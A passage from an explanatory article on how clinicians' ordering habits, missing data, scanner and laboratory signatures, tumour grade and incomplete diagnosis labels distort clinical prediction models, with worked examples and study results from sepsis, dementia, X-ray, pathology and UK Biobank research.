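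Leakage explains only part of the drop at Michigan. Models also have less data earlier in a stay. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran's group therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If earlier and sparser data lowered the AUROC of Epic's model by the same 0.09, its reliance on orders would account for the other 0.06 or so of its 0.15 drop. This is a rough split from one hospital, and nursing scores may also reflect worry about a patient.

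Epic released a second version in 2022, and it performs better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before formal sepsis and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first sign that clinicians suspected it. Its inputs still include medications and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so using clinicians' actions as inputs does not by itself make a model useless before they act. The AUROC still depends heavily on how researchers count predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the same version when they used each patient's highest score, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

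### A useful signal that can break

Researchers disagree about whether a model should use information such as the time a test was ordered. Agniel's team object to calling it noise and argue that models should include it explicitly, because a 4 am order reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which the record seldom holds in any other form. An insurer forecasting costs has no reason to care where an accurate prediction comes from, but a doctor deciding whether to treat already knows that the test was ordered, so a warning based on the order adds little.

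The other objection is that the signal depends on local habits. Consider 1,000 admissions, 100 of which end in serious deterioration. Doctors order a lactate test for 80 of those 100 patients and for 90 of the other 900. By the same arithmetic as for the enrolment ratio,

odds of deterioration given an order = odds overall × P(order | deterioration) / P(order | no deterioration) = (1/9) × (0.8/0.1) = 8/9,

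which is a risk of 47%. Patients without an order have a risk of 20 in 830, or 2.4%. A model that uses only the presence of the test has an AUROC of 0.85. The hospital then adds lactate to the blood panel that every patient gets on admission. The model now gives everyone a risk of 47%, predicts 470 deteriorations where there will be 100, and has an AUROC of 0.5, although nobody's health has changed. A real model would also have the lactate result and would go less badly wrong, but the direction of the error would be the same.

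Clinical habits change, and Agniel and colleagues cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. They accept that a survival model built on their data might work only at the two Boston hospitals, and that developers would need to update any such model as practice changed. Wong's group found that the cutoff score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. Differences in ordering habits are only one possible cause of this variation, because the patients also differed and each system had tuned the model to its own data.

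### Gaps in a dementia study

Gaps in UK Biobank data follow the opposite pattern to those in All of Us. UK Biobank offered its volunteers a largely standard set of measurements at enrolment, so a gap often means that someone skipped a question or could not finish a task. The dementia risk score *ITU-DESC* (Kavaklı and Tek, 2026) used data from 500,410 participants, followed for a median of 16.6 years. Of its 38 inputs, only age was complete for everyone. Each of the other 37 was missing more often among people who later developed dementia, and 33 of these associations remained after adjustment for age, sex, education, deprivation and other factors.

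| Inputs missing | Participants | Later developed dementia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 247,200 | 1.76% |
| 1 | 138,901 | 2.38% |
| 2 | 45,172 | 3.24% |
| 3–4 | 29,081 | 3.61% |
| 5 or more | 40,056 | 3.01% |

The gap most strongly linked to later dementia was in a memory game in which participants match pairs of cards. The time for the second round was missing for 10.2% of those who later developed dementia and 3.8% of the others. Some of the first group may not have finished because their memory was already declining, in which case the gap is a symptom. Missing blood results had a much weaker link to dementia, and Kavaklı and Tek consider them more closely tied to the study's procedures. They could not reliably separate the two kinds of gap in advance, so they withheld both from the model.

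They used random hot-deck imputation, which fills each gap with a value drawn at random from those recorded for other participants in the training data, so the value is unrelated to the person who receives it. They ran the selection of inputs ten times on 7,977 candidates, each time with a new set of random draws, and kept the 38 inputs selected in at least eight runs. They also removed the year of each diagnosis from the candidates, because filling those gaps would have given diagnosis dates to people who never had the disease.

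ITU-DESC reached an AUROC of 0.853 on 50,041 participants set aside for testing. The best rival, UKB-DRP, reached 0.841 when Kavaklı and Tek filled its gaps at random too, and 0.847 when it could use the gaps as its developers intended. Knowing which values were missing therefore raised UKB-DRP's AUROC by only about 0.006, and removing that information accounted for roughly half of ITU-DESC's 0.012 lead. Kavaklı and Tek acknowledge that the older scores in the comparison may have been disadvantaged in the same way.

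Random filling also weakens real associations between markers and disease. If half of people have a high level of a marker and an 8% risk of dementia, and the other half have a low level and a 2% risk, filling 20% of the values at random changes the apparent risks to 7.4% and 2.6%. The gene variant APOE ε4, one of the score's most important inputs, was missing for 17.8% of participants. The method may also fail to hide some gaps. The liver enzymes AST and ALT normally rise and fall together, so drawing each value independently can produce an unusual pair that a flexible model could learn to detect.

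These losses may be worth accepting because a model trained without the gaps should work better on data from other sources. Kavaklı and Tek have not yet tested this, since all their data come from UK Biobank, and they call for external validation.

### Indicators, imputation and dropping inputs

A developer with incomplete data has several options, which differ in how much the model can learn from the gaps.

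| Method | Can the model learn from the gap? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missingness indicator | Yes | Predictions can fail when recording habits change |
| Fill with the average | Often | The same, but harder to notice |
| Fill with a value predicted from other inputs | Partly | Can be wrong if untested people differ from tested ones |
| Fill with a random recorded value | Very little | Weakens real links |
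| Drop the input | No | Loses the measurements too |
| Drop people with gaps | No | Leaves a selected group |

A missingness indicator is an extra yes-or-no input that marks whether a value is absent. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of predicting bloodstream infections from central lines, explains that the absence of a test may itself reflect the patient's condition, so including the indicator can improve predictions. Some tree-based models use missingness without an added input by sending patients with a missing value down their own branch. Filling gaps with the average can also reveal which values were missing, because a flexible model can detect that thousands of people share exactly the same value and treat it as an indicator.

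Predicting a missing value from the patient's other data keeps more of the real relationships between variables. This works if, among patients with the same recorded data, those without the test resemble those with it. But doctors often skip a test because a patient looks well, and this may not be recorded. Albumin, for example, tends to fall in serious illness, so a formula learned from tested patients would fill in values that are too low for untested ones. Kavaklı and Tek rejected this approach for another reason, that it could bring back the patterns of measurement they wanted to remove.

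When missing values are filled in at random, a patient with no genetic test may be assigned two copies of APOE ε4 in one draw and none in the next, with a different predicted risk each time. Averaging over many draws would make the prediction more stable. Kavaklı and Tek intend their score for researchers and analysts, not for autonomous clinical use.

Dropping an input removes its gaps and timing, but also any information in the measurement itself. At Michigan this made little difference to performance. The comparison model, which left out clinicians' orders, had an AUROC of 0.60 up to the time patients met the sepsis criteria, against 0.62 for Epic's model. Dropping inputs in the dementia study would have lost more information, since the memory game and APOE ε4 are both useful predictors. Dropping the people with missing data instead would have left only 49.4% of the participants, who were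 younger, better educated and less deprived than the rest. This would have reintroduced the selection problem that a complete dataset was supposed to avoid.

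## Scanners, hospitals and marks in medical images

A developer who distrusts an input from a health record can drop it from the model. Removing unwanted information from an X-ray or a tissue slide is much harder, because the same pixels contain both signs of disease and traces of how the hospital made the image. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to predict 20 things from the image alone. The models identified the type of scanner with an AUROC of 1.00 and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79, about the same as for whether the hip was broken (0.78).

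### What the pixels record

A chest X-ray looks different depending on how ill the patient is. The beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand. Staff bring a portable machine to patients too ill to leave the ward, and the beam usually passes through them from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Technicians mark left or right with a metal token that shows in the corner of the image, and the tokens vary between hospitals. The scanner's software adjusts the contrast, and the archive may compress the file. Researchers then shrink the image, often to 224 by 224 pixels, which can erase faint signs of disease while leaving large differences in brightness and framing.

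An image's site signature is the set of traces that reveal which hospital or laboratory produced it. These traces are harmless if they are unrelated to the label. But hospitals send sicker patients to different rooms, machines and staff, so a trace often predicts the label. The trace then becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease.

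### Two hospitals and a third

Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia detector on 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats very ill people, and 30% of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 3% at hospital B. The only sign of the disease is a shadow on the lung, which appears in 70% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others at both hospitals. A model that uses only the shadow has an AUROC of 0.75 and an average logarithmic loss of 0.371, while one that also uses the hospital has an AUROC of 0.85 and a loss of 0.307. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the model that uses the hospital.

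The hospital is a stronger clue than the shadow. The odds of pneumonia are (0.3/0.7)/(0.03/0.97), or about 14, times as high for an X-ray from A as for one from B. They are (0.7/0.2)/(0.3/0.8), or about 9, times as high for an X-ray with a shadow as for a clear one. A clear X-ray from A therefore gets a higher predicted risk than an X-ray with a shadow from B.

The developer then sells the model to a third hospital, where 10% of patients have pneumonia. This hospital owns some scanners like A's and some like B's, and patients go to whichever is free.

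| Scanner resembles | Shadow on the lung? | Risk the model gives | True risk at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | yes | 60% | 28% |
| A's | no | 14% | 4% |
| B's | yes | 10% | 28% |
| B's | no | 1% | 4% |

If patients divide evenly between the two kinds of scanner, the model's AUROC is 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the model that uses only the shadow. Someone choosing between the two models by testing them on held-out X-rays from A and B would have picked the wrong one.

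The second model's risks are correct at A and B for as long as the pneumonia rates there stay the same. But it ranks patients within either hospital no better than the first model does. All of A's patients come from the same hospital, so recognising the hospital can't help to rank them, and the AUROC within A is still 0.75. The AUROC rises to 0.85 only when patients from both hospitals are ranked together.

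### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran the first large test of this problem in X-rays, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a convolutional neural network, the standard type of image model at the time, on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together.

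On new X-rays from those two sites, Mount Sinai and NIH, the network had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Most of the difference came from pooling the two sites' patients in one test. The same network reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

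Zech's group then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the group deliberately varied how the cases were divided between the sites.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, new X-rays from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
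| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every imbalance raised the score on the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.09. No single fall in that column is convincing, but the score fell in all four unbalanced sets, and the gap between the last two columns is significant in each.

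The group trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens helped, but hiding them would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Training on data from a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered why only when they inspected the images manually. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with inverted colours, so air looked white.

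Some of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate may also reflect labelling. The software that read its radiologists' reports counted an X-ray as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. A network that recognises the hospital learns this difference in labelling along with the real difference in disease.

### Hip fractures and matched patients

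The hip X-rays allowed a more direct test of how much a model relies on these traces. Badgeley and colleagues paired each of the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture with one that showed none, from a patient who was similar in other ways. If the model detects broken bone, it should tell the X-rays in each pair apart as well as it did before the pairing.

| Pairs matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random pairs) | 0.77 |
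| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching the model was no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have shown almost nothing.

The researchers ran the same test on a hip-fracture model built in Adelaide by Gale and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, but the near-perfect score suggests that the model relied little on shortcuts. The Adelaide developers had first trained a network to find the hip joint and crop the image to it, and they kept the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model used the whole X-ray at 299 by 299, learned from just ten summary numbers per image, and had only 572 fractures in its training data. Plausibly, a model relies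 on shortcuts when the signs of a fracture are hard to learn from the information it is given, but the two models differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

### COVID-19 and the worst case

In 2020 many groups published neural networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The disease was new and no hospital had many images to share, so developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. The label then matched the source exactly, so a network could predict it from any systematic difference between the collections.

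DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt an AI detector for COVID-19 in X-rays. The positive images came from a collection of 408, many cropped from figures in scientific articles, and the negative images came from the NIH. The network did well on held-out images of the same kind but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. They also trained a network on Valencia's data, expecting it to do better because the positives and negatives came from the same regional hospital system. It failed in much the same way on the first dataset. Simpler networks did no better, and neither did networks trained with stricter labels, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

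To find the shortcuts, the group used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the corners of the image as well as the lungs. When the group swapped the markers in one pair of images, from an infected and an uninfected patient, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

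Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut, because networks can also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there, and both can still correlate with COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues therefore attribute only a minority of the models' performance to real signs of the disease. Few patients, if any, are likely to have been harmed. In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave judged clinical use of these models to be rare or nonexistent, since doctors normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

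### Drains, rulers and ink

Some shortcuts come from treatment and would work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a tube into the chest to drain the air, and the tube is much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of the lung. Suppose 60% of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain, against 1% of the others. A model that detects only drains would have an AUROC of about 0.80, and would score about the same at another hospital that uses drains. Patients who have just arrived in an emergency department do not have drains yet, so the model's AUROC among them would be 0.5. Zech and colleagues warn that drains are frequent in the NIH's images of pneumothorax, and that a model relying on them could miss the patients who still need treatment.

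Dermatologists may draw on the skin around a mole they intend to remove, or photograph it next to a ruler. They do so more often when they suspect cancer, so the ink or ruler predicts the label. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), which presents software that searches for shortcuts, lists rulers and chest drains among the visible artefacts that earlier work had found models relying on. Developers can often crop out a ruler, but a drain that lies across the lung is harder to remove without hiding the disease.

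### Site signatures in tissue slides

A laboratory freezes a piece of tumour or fixes it in formalin and sets it in paraffin wax, then cuts a thin section and stains it with the dyes haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink). A scanner turns the slide into a digital image. Dye recipes, staining times, section thickness and file compression all vary between laboratories.

Many slide models are trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from hundreds of hospitals and tissue banks. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a network to identify which site supplied each slide. For six cancers, its average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A model that predicted the site from patients' clinical characteristics averaged only 0.623, so most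 of the site signature probably comes from how sites prepared and scanned the slides, not from differences between patients.

The signature matters because sites also differ in their patients. In the breast cancer data, only two of the larger sites had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. Developers usually test a model by cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, three parts, train on two, test on the third and rotate. If all three parts contain slides from those two sites, a model can learn to recognise the sites and score well by predicting progression for their slides, without learning anything about tumours.

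To prevent this, Howard's group kept all of a site's slides in the same part. Allocating whole sites at random could put most of the patients with a rare mutation in one part, so they used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to search for the allocation that made the parts as similar as possible. For 32 of the 58 features they studied, such as mutations and tumour stage, the balance was as good as in an ordinary split. Seven features had a serious imbalance, all of them in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites had contributed.

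The average AUROC fell by 0.069 with the site-preserving split. Models had seemed able to predict 56 of the 58 features under ordinary cross-validation, but 20 of those 56 were no longer significantly detectable. Not all of this fall is due to shortcuts, since a model that relies on real tissue features may also do worse on staining styles absent from its training data. Either way, the lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how a model will do at a new hospital. The split makes the estimate more realistic, but a model trained on several sites can still learn their signatures.

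### Stain normalisation and harmonisation

Harmonisation means processing images from different sites so that they look alike. For slides, the usual method is stain normalisation, which shifts each slide's colours towards a common standard. Another approach, colour augmentation, changes the colours at random during training so that the model learns not to rely on them.

Neither method removed the site signature in Howard and colleagues' tests. The average AUROC for identifying the site stayed above 0.850 in all six cancers after every kind of stain normalisation they tried. Converting the slides to greyscale reduced the AUROC most. Normalisation reduced some differences in average colour and brightness but had little effect on texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies. They also added an artificial staining fault to 23 of 69 slides from one hospital. A network identified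 the faulty slides with an AUROC of 1.00, and still reached 0.934 after the best normalisation. These methods date from 2021 or earlier.

Foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on many images and then adapt to particular tasks, might learn to ignore such differences because their training images include more of them. The evidence from older networks isn't encouraging. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the one pretrained on everyday photographs identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while those from KimiaNet, pretrained to classify cancers, did so with more than 86%. KimiaNet's training images came from TCGA itself, which may have made its features better at distinguishing the collection's hospitals. The Warwick study described below found that TITAN, a newer foundation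 model pretrained on 330,000 slides with their pathology reports, still relies on tumour grade and related features. The study didn't test whether TITAN's features also identify the hospital, so it doesn't show whether the larger training set removed the signature.

Harmonisation also has a limit that better software can't remove. If disease rates differ between sites, removing information about the site also removes some information about the disease. In the COVID-19 datasets, where the source and the label matched perfectly, DeGrave's group point out that training a model to ignore the source cannot work. The remedy then has to come from the data. DeGrave and Janizek suggest, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. Zech's balanced training set supports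 this suggestion, since it was the only one of the five with no real performance gap between the training hospitals and Indiana.

### Tumour grade as a shortcut

A slide model can also learn a shortcut from the tumour itself. Many developers train models to predict biomarkers from ordinary stained slides, which are cheaper than molecular tests. Biomarkers here are molecular features, such as gene mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. But biomarkers tend to occur together, and some are more common in high-grade tumours, whose cells look very abnormal under the microscope. A model can then use grade as a shortcut to predict a biomarker, as the model in the pneumonia example used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

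A team at the University of Warwick tested this on 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, 2026) reports results for several types of model, including one built on TITAN. The team measured each model's AUROC for all patients and then within groups of patients who had the same tumour grade, a similar number of tumour mutations, or the same status for another biomarker. If a model detects the biomarker itself, its AUROC should stay about the same within these groups.

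| Biomarker and cancer | Data | AUROC, all grades | AUROC within grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutation, breast | TCGA | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast (White patients) | TCGA | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrium | TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrium | CPTAC, a separate collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

The last two rows show the same TITAN-based model, trained on TCGA. Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on TCGA's high-grade endometrial tumours but 0.36 on CPTAC's, so in CPTAC it tended to rank tumours without the mutation above those with it. Dawood's explanation is that high-grade tumours are more likely than lower-grade ones to have the mutation in TCGA, but less likely in CPTAC. Since all the tumours in this comparison were high-grade, this would explain the drop only if the reversed link between grade and mutation also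 held among high-grade tumours.

In colorectal cancer, tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), which results from faulty DNA repair, often also carry a mutation in the gene BRAF. Models that predicted MSI did much worse within groups of patients who had the same BRAF status, and models that predicted BRAF mutations did much worse within groups who had the same MSI status. Doctors treat MSI with immunotherapy and the BRAF mutation with drugs that block the mutated protein, so confusing the two could lead them to choose the wrong drug.

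The models also added little to a pathologist's grading of the tumour. They predicted some biomarkers with just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% from grade alone, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

The breast cancer figure for TP53 needs some caution, because the team trained a separate model for each grade, and training on fewer patients also lowers performance. An AUROC of 0.73 within a grade also shows that the slides hold some information about the mutation beyond the grade. The team added TITAN because a reviewer asked whether the failures were specific to the chosen models, and its AUROC also fell within strata. Training a single model to predict all the biomarkers together didn't prevent the drop.

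Dawood's team concludes that slide models can't replace molecular tests at present, and that developers should report accuracy within strata and compare their models with grade alone. The team still sees a role for the models in deciding which patients to test first, with a molecular test to confirm the result, and in research where little tissue is left.

Correlated features can help patients even when they are not the biomarker itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that routine slides contain molecular information that models can extract. Grade is also a real property of the tumour, unlike the brand of a scanner. If a clinic can afford to sequence only a third of its tumours, a model that ranks tumours by how likely they are to carry the mutation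 can be useful there even if it relies entirely on grade. This holds only if grade and the mutation are correlated in that clinic's patients, and the CPTAC results show that they may not be.

A prediction that mostly restates a tumour's grade adds little for the pathologist who has just graded it, just as a warning based on a doctor's own test orders adds little for that doctor. Badgeley and colleagues also warn that a doctor unaware of the overlap may count the same evidence twice. They simulated this by combining their hip-fracture model's prediction with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together, so double counting reduced performance only slightly in that case.

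## Who gets tested and diagnosed

Shortcuts enter a model through its inputs, but clinical practice also shapes the label. In health records the label is usually a recorded diagnosis. A patient gets one only if a doctor orders a test, the test finds the disease and someone enters a code. Leaving false diagnoses aside, and with X again standing for the model's inputs,

P(Y* = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(tested and recorded | Y = 1, X).

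The last term, here called the recording rate, is the share of people with the disease whose diagnosis reaches the records. The model learns the product of the two terms, which can't be separated using the records alone. If 10% of people have a recorded diagnosis, it could be that 10% have the disease and doctors found them all, or that 20% have it and doctors found half.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each have a disease rate of 20%. Doctors test 90% of the affected people in group A and 50% of those in group B. Every test is accurate, and every positive result is recorded as a diagnosis code.

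| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| People with a recorded diagnosis | 180 (18%) | 100 (10%) |
| Disease among people without a diagnosis | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 100 of 900 (11%) |

A model whose inputs reveal the group predicts a risk of 18% for group A and 10% for group B. It looks well calibrated on held-out patients because diagnoses are missing from their labels at the same rates. If doctors offer treatment at a predicted risk of 15%, nobody in group B qualifies. A clinic that uses the model to decide whom to test next would start with group A, where one undiagnosed person in 41 has the disease, and leave out group B, where one in nine does. The extra tests would add diagnoses to group A's records, and the next version of the model would learn a wider gap between the groups. If the inputs contain no information about the group, the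 model predicts 14% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

### Selective testing

Many developers count a patient with no test result as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what this does when doctors test some groups more than others. It calls any difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship, which can be reasonable if, for instance, one group has less of the disease. It uses "undertesting" only when patients at the same risk have different chances of being tested.

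Undertesting doesn't always distort a model's ranking of patients. If doctors test the highest-risk patients first, the cases they miss are lower-risk, so the model can still rank patients correctly even though its predicted risks are too low. In a simulation with two groups, one at higher risk than the other, undertesting the low-risk group left the difference in AUROC between the groups at 0.01 or less, because that group had few cases to miss. Undertesting the high-risk group steadily widened the difference. AUROC also differed between the groups when their signs of disease differed and testing did not follow each group's own signs. This may happen with heart attacks, since women's symptoms can differ from men's.

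Chang and colleagues compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used dataset from a Boston hospital, across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. For seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, Black patients were significantly less likely to have the test. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it doesn't prove undertesting. The difference still matters for labels, because a sepsis label can depend on a blood culture.

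### Costs as a stand-in for illness

A label can be complete and accurate and still measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one that predicts health care costs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Costs are a convenient proxy label (a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants to predict) because insurers already record them and sick people tend to have higher costs. But Black patients have worse access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick White patients.

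Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. Black patients cost 12% more per year on average but had 58% more active chronic conditions. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

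The count of chronic conditions comes from recorded diagnoses, so it leaves out undiagnosed illness. If doctors at the hospital missed more illness in Black patients than in White ones, the real difference at the cut-off was larger than one condition.

### Blood tests for everyone

Researchers can't count missed diagnoses from hospital records, because untested patients have no results. UK Biobank makes this count possible because it tested every volunteer's blood at enrolment. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants whose general practice data covered at least the year before enrolment.

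They chose three conditions, each with an agreed threshold. For diabetes it was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, of 48 mmol/mol or more. For chronic kidney disease, two separate estimates of how fast the kidneys filter blood both had to be below 60 mL/min/1.73 m². For anaemia it was haemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. They then searched for earlier signs that someone had recognised the condition, such as a diagnosis code, the participant's own report or, for diabetes and anaemia, a relevant prescription.

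| Condition | Participants with a value in the disease range | No earlier record | Of those, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6,663 | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1,967 | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 7,600 | 62% | 31% |

Not all of these are missed diagnoses. A doctor may reasonably decide that slightly low haemoglobin does not need a diagnosis code, and doctors recorded severe anaemia more often. Within five years, 23% of people less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold had a record of anaemia, compared with 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below it. Some low values were also temporary. UK Biobank measured some volunteers again in 2012–2013. Of the 452 who had been anaemic at the first measurement and still had no record of it, only 26% were still in the anaemic range.

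Judgement and fluctuation don't seem to explain every missing diagnosis, however. Some participants still had no diagnosis after two abnormal results at their own general practice, at least 90 days apart. Within a year of the second result, doctors had recorded kidney disease in only 36% of them and anaemia in 24%.

The recording rate also varied widely between people. Jeong and colleagues used information such as age and recent appointments to predict which participants with diabetes-range blood sugar already had diabetes on record. In the tenth with the lowest predicted chance, 20% did, compared with 98% in the tenth with the highest. Diagnosis itself explains some of this difference, because people with known diabetes have regular blood tests and appointments. But a model trained on the records can learn the same pattern and use it to recognise people already under care.

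### Training on diagnoses or on measurements

The group then trained models for case finding, which means choosing which undiagnosed people to test. Every model had the same 627 inputs from the records before enrolment, and none had the enrolment blood results as an input. The label for one set of models was a recorded diagnosis. The label for another set was a blood value in the disease range, and those models were trained only on participants without a diagnosis. The researchers scored held-out participants who had no diagnosis, selected the 10% with the highest scores and counted how many had a value in the disease range.

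| Condition | Found per 1,000 tested, trained on diagnoses | Found per 1,000 tested, trained on blood values | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15.2 | 20.5 | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 13.2 | 17.1 | 23% |
| Anaemia | 64.7 | 91.6 | 29% |

These figures are for gradient boosting, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. For anaemia, a doctor following the diagnosis-trained model would test 15 people to find one case, compared with 11 using the other model and 33 choosing people at random.

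The two sets of models differ in their training populations as well as their labels, because only the first set's training data included people who already had a diagnosis. To separate these effects, Jeong's group trained another model on the same people as the diagnosis-trained model, but counted a person as positive if they had either a diagnosis or a blood value in the disease range. The diagnosis-trained model found 8 to 20% fewer cases than this one, which is a better estimate of the effect of missing diagnoses alone.

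The shortfall grew to 32% for diabetes and 48% for anaemia when the researchers counted only people with more extreme values, which are less likely to be temporary. Logistic regression gave similar results to boosting for diabetes and anaemia. For kidney disease, logistic regression showed a 17% shortfall with 115 inputs but none with all 627, probably because about 500 cases were too few to train the measurement-based model on so many inputs.

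### When later diagnoses are the test

Most developers lack blood results for everyone, so they often test a case-finding model by checking who is later diagnosed. Jeong and colleagues scored their anaemia models against both blood results and later diagnoses. One model had a third kind of label, an anaemia diagnosis in the five years after enrolment.

| Label used in training | AUROC for low haemoglobin at enrolment | AUROC for an anaemia diagnosis within five years |
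|---|---|---|
| Earlier diagnosis | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Earlier diagnosis or low haemoglobin | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Diagnosis within five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The model that scored best against later diagnoses was the worst at finding existing anaemia, so a developer who relied on later diagnoses to choose a model would have picked it.

Slow recording is only part of the reason. In the study, roughly 15% of the people who received a first anaemia diagnosis within five years had low haemoglobin at enrolment. Most of the others presumably became anaemic afterwards. Later diagnoses are therefore a fair test of a model that forecasts anaemia, but a poor test of one that finds people who already have it. For diabetes, where doctors recorded most cases fairly quickly, models trained on later diagnoses and on blood values found nearly the same number of cases,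 20.8 and 20.5 per 1,000 tested respectively.

### Groups that the records miss

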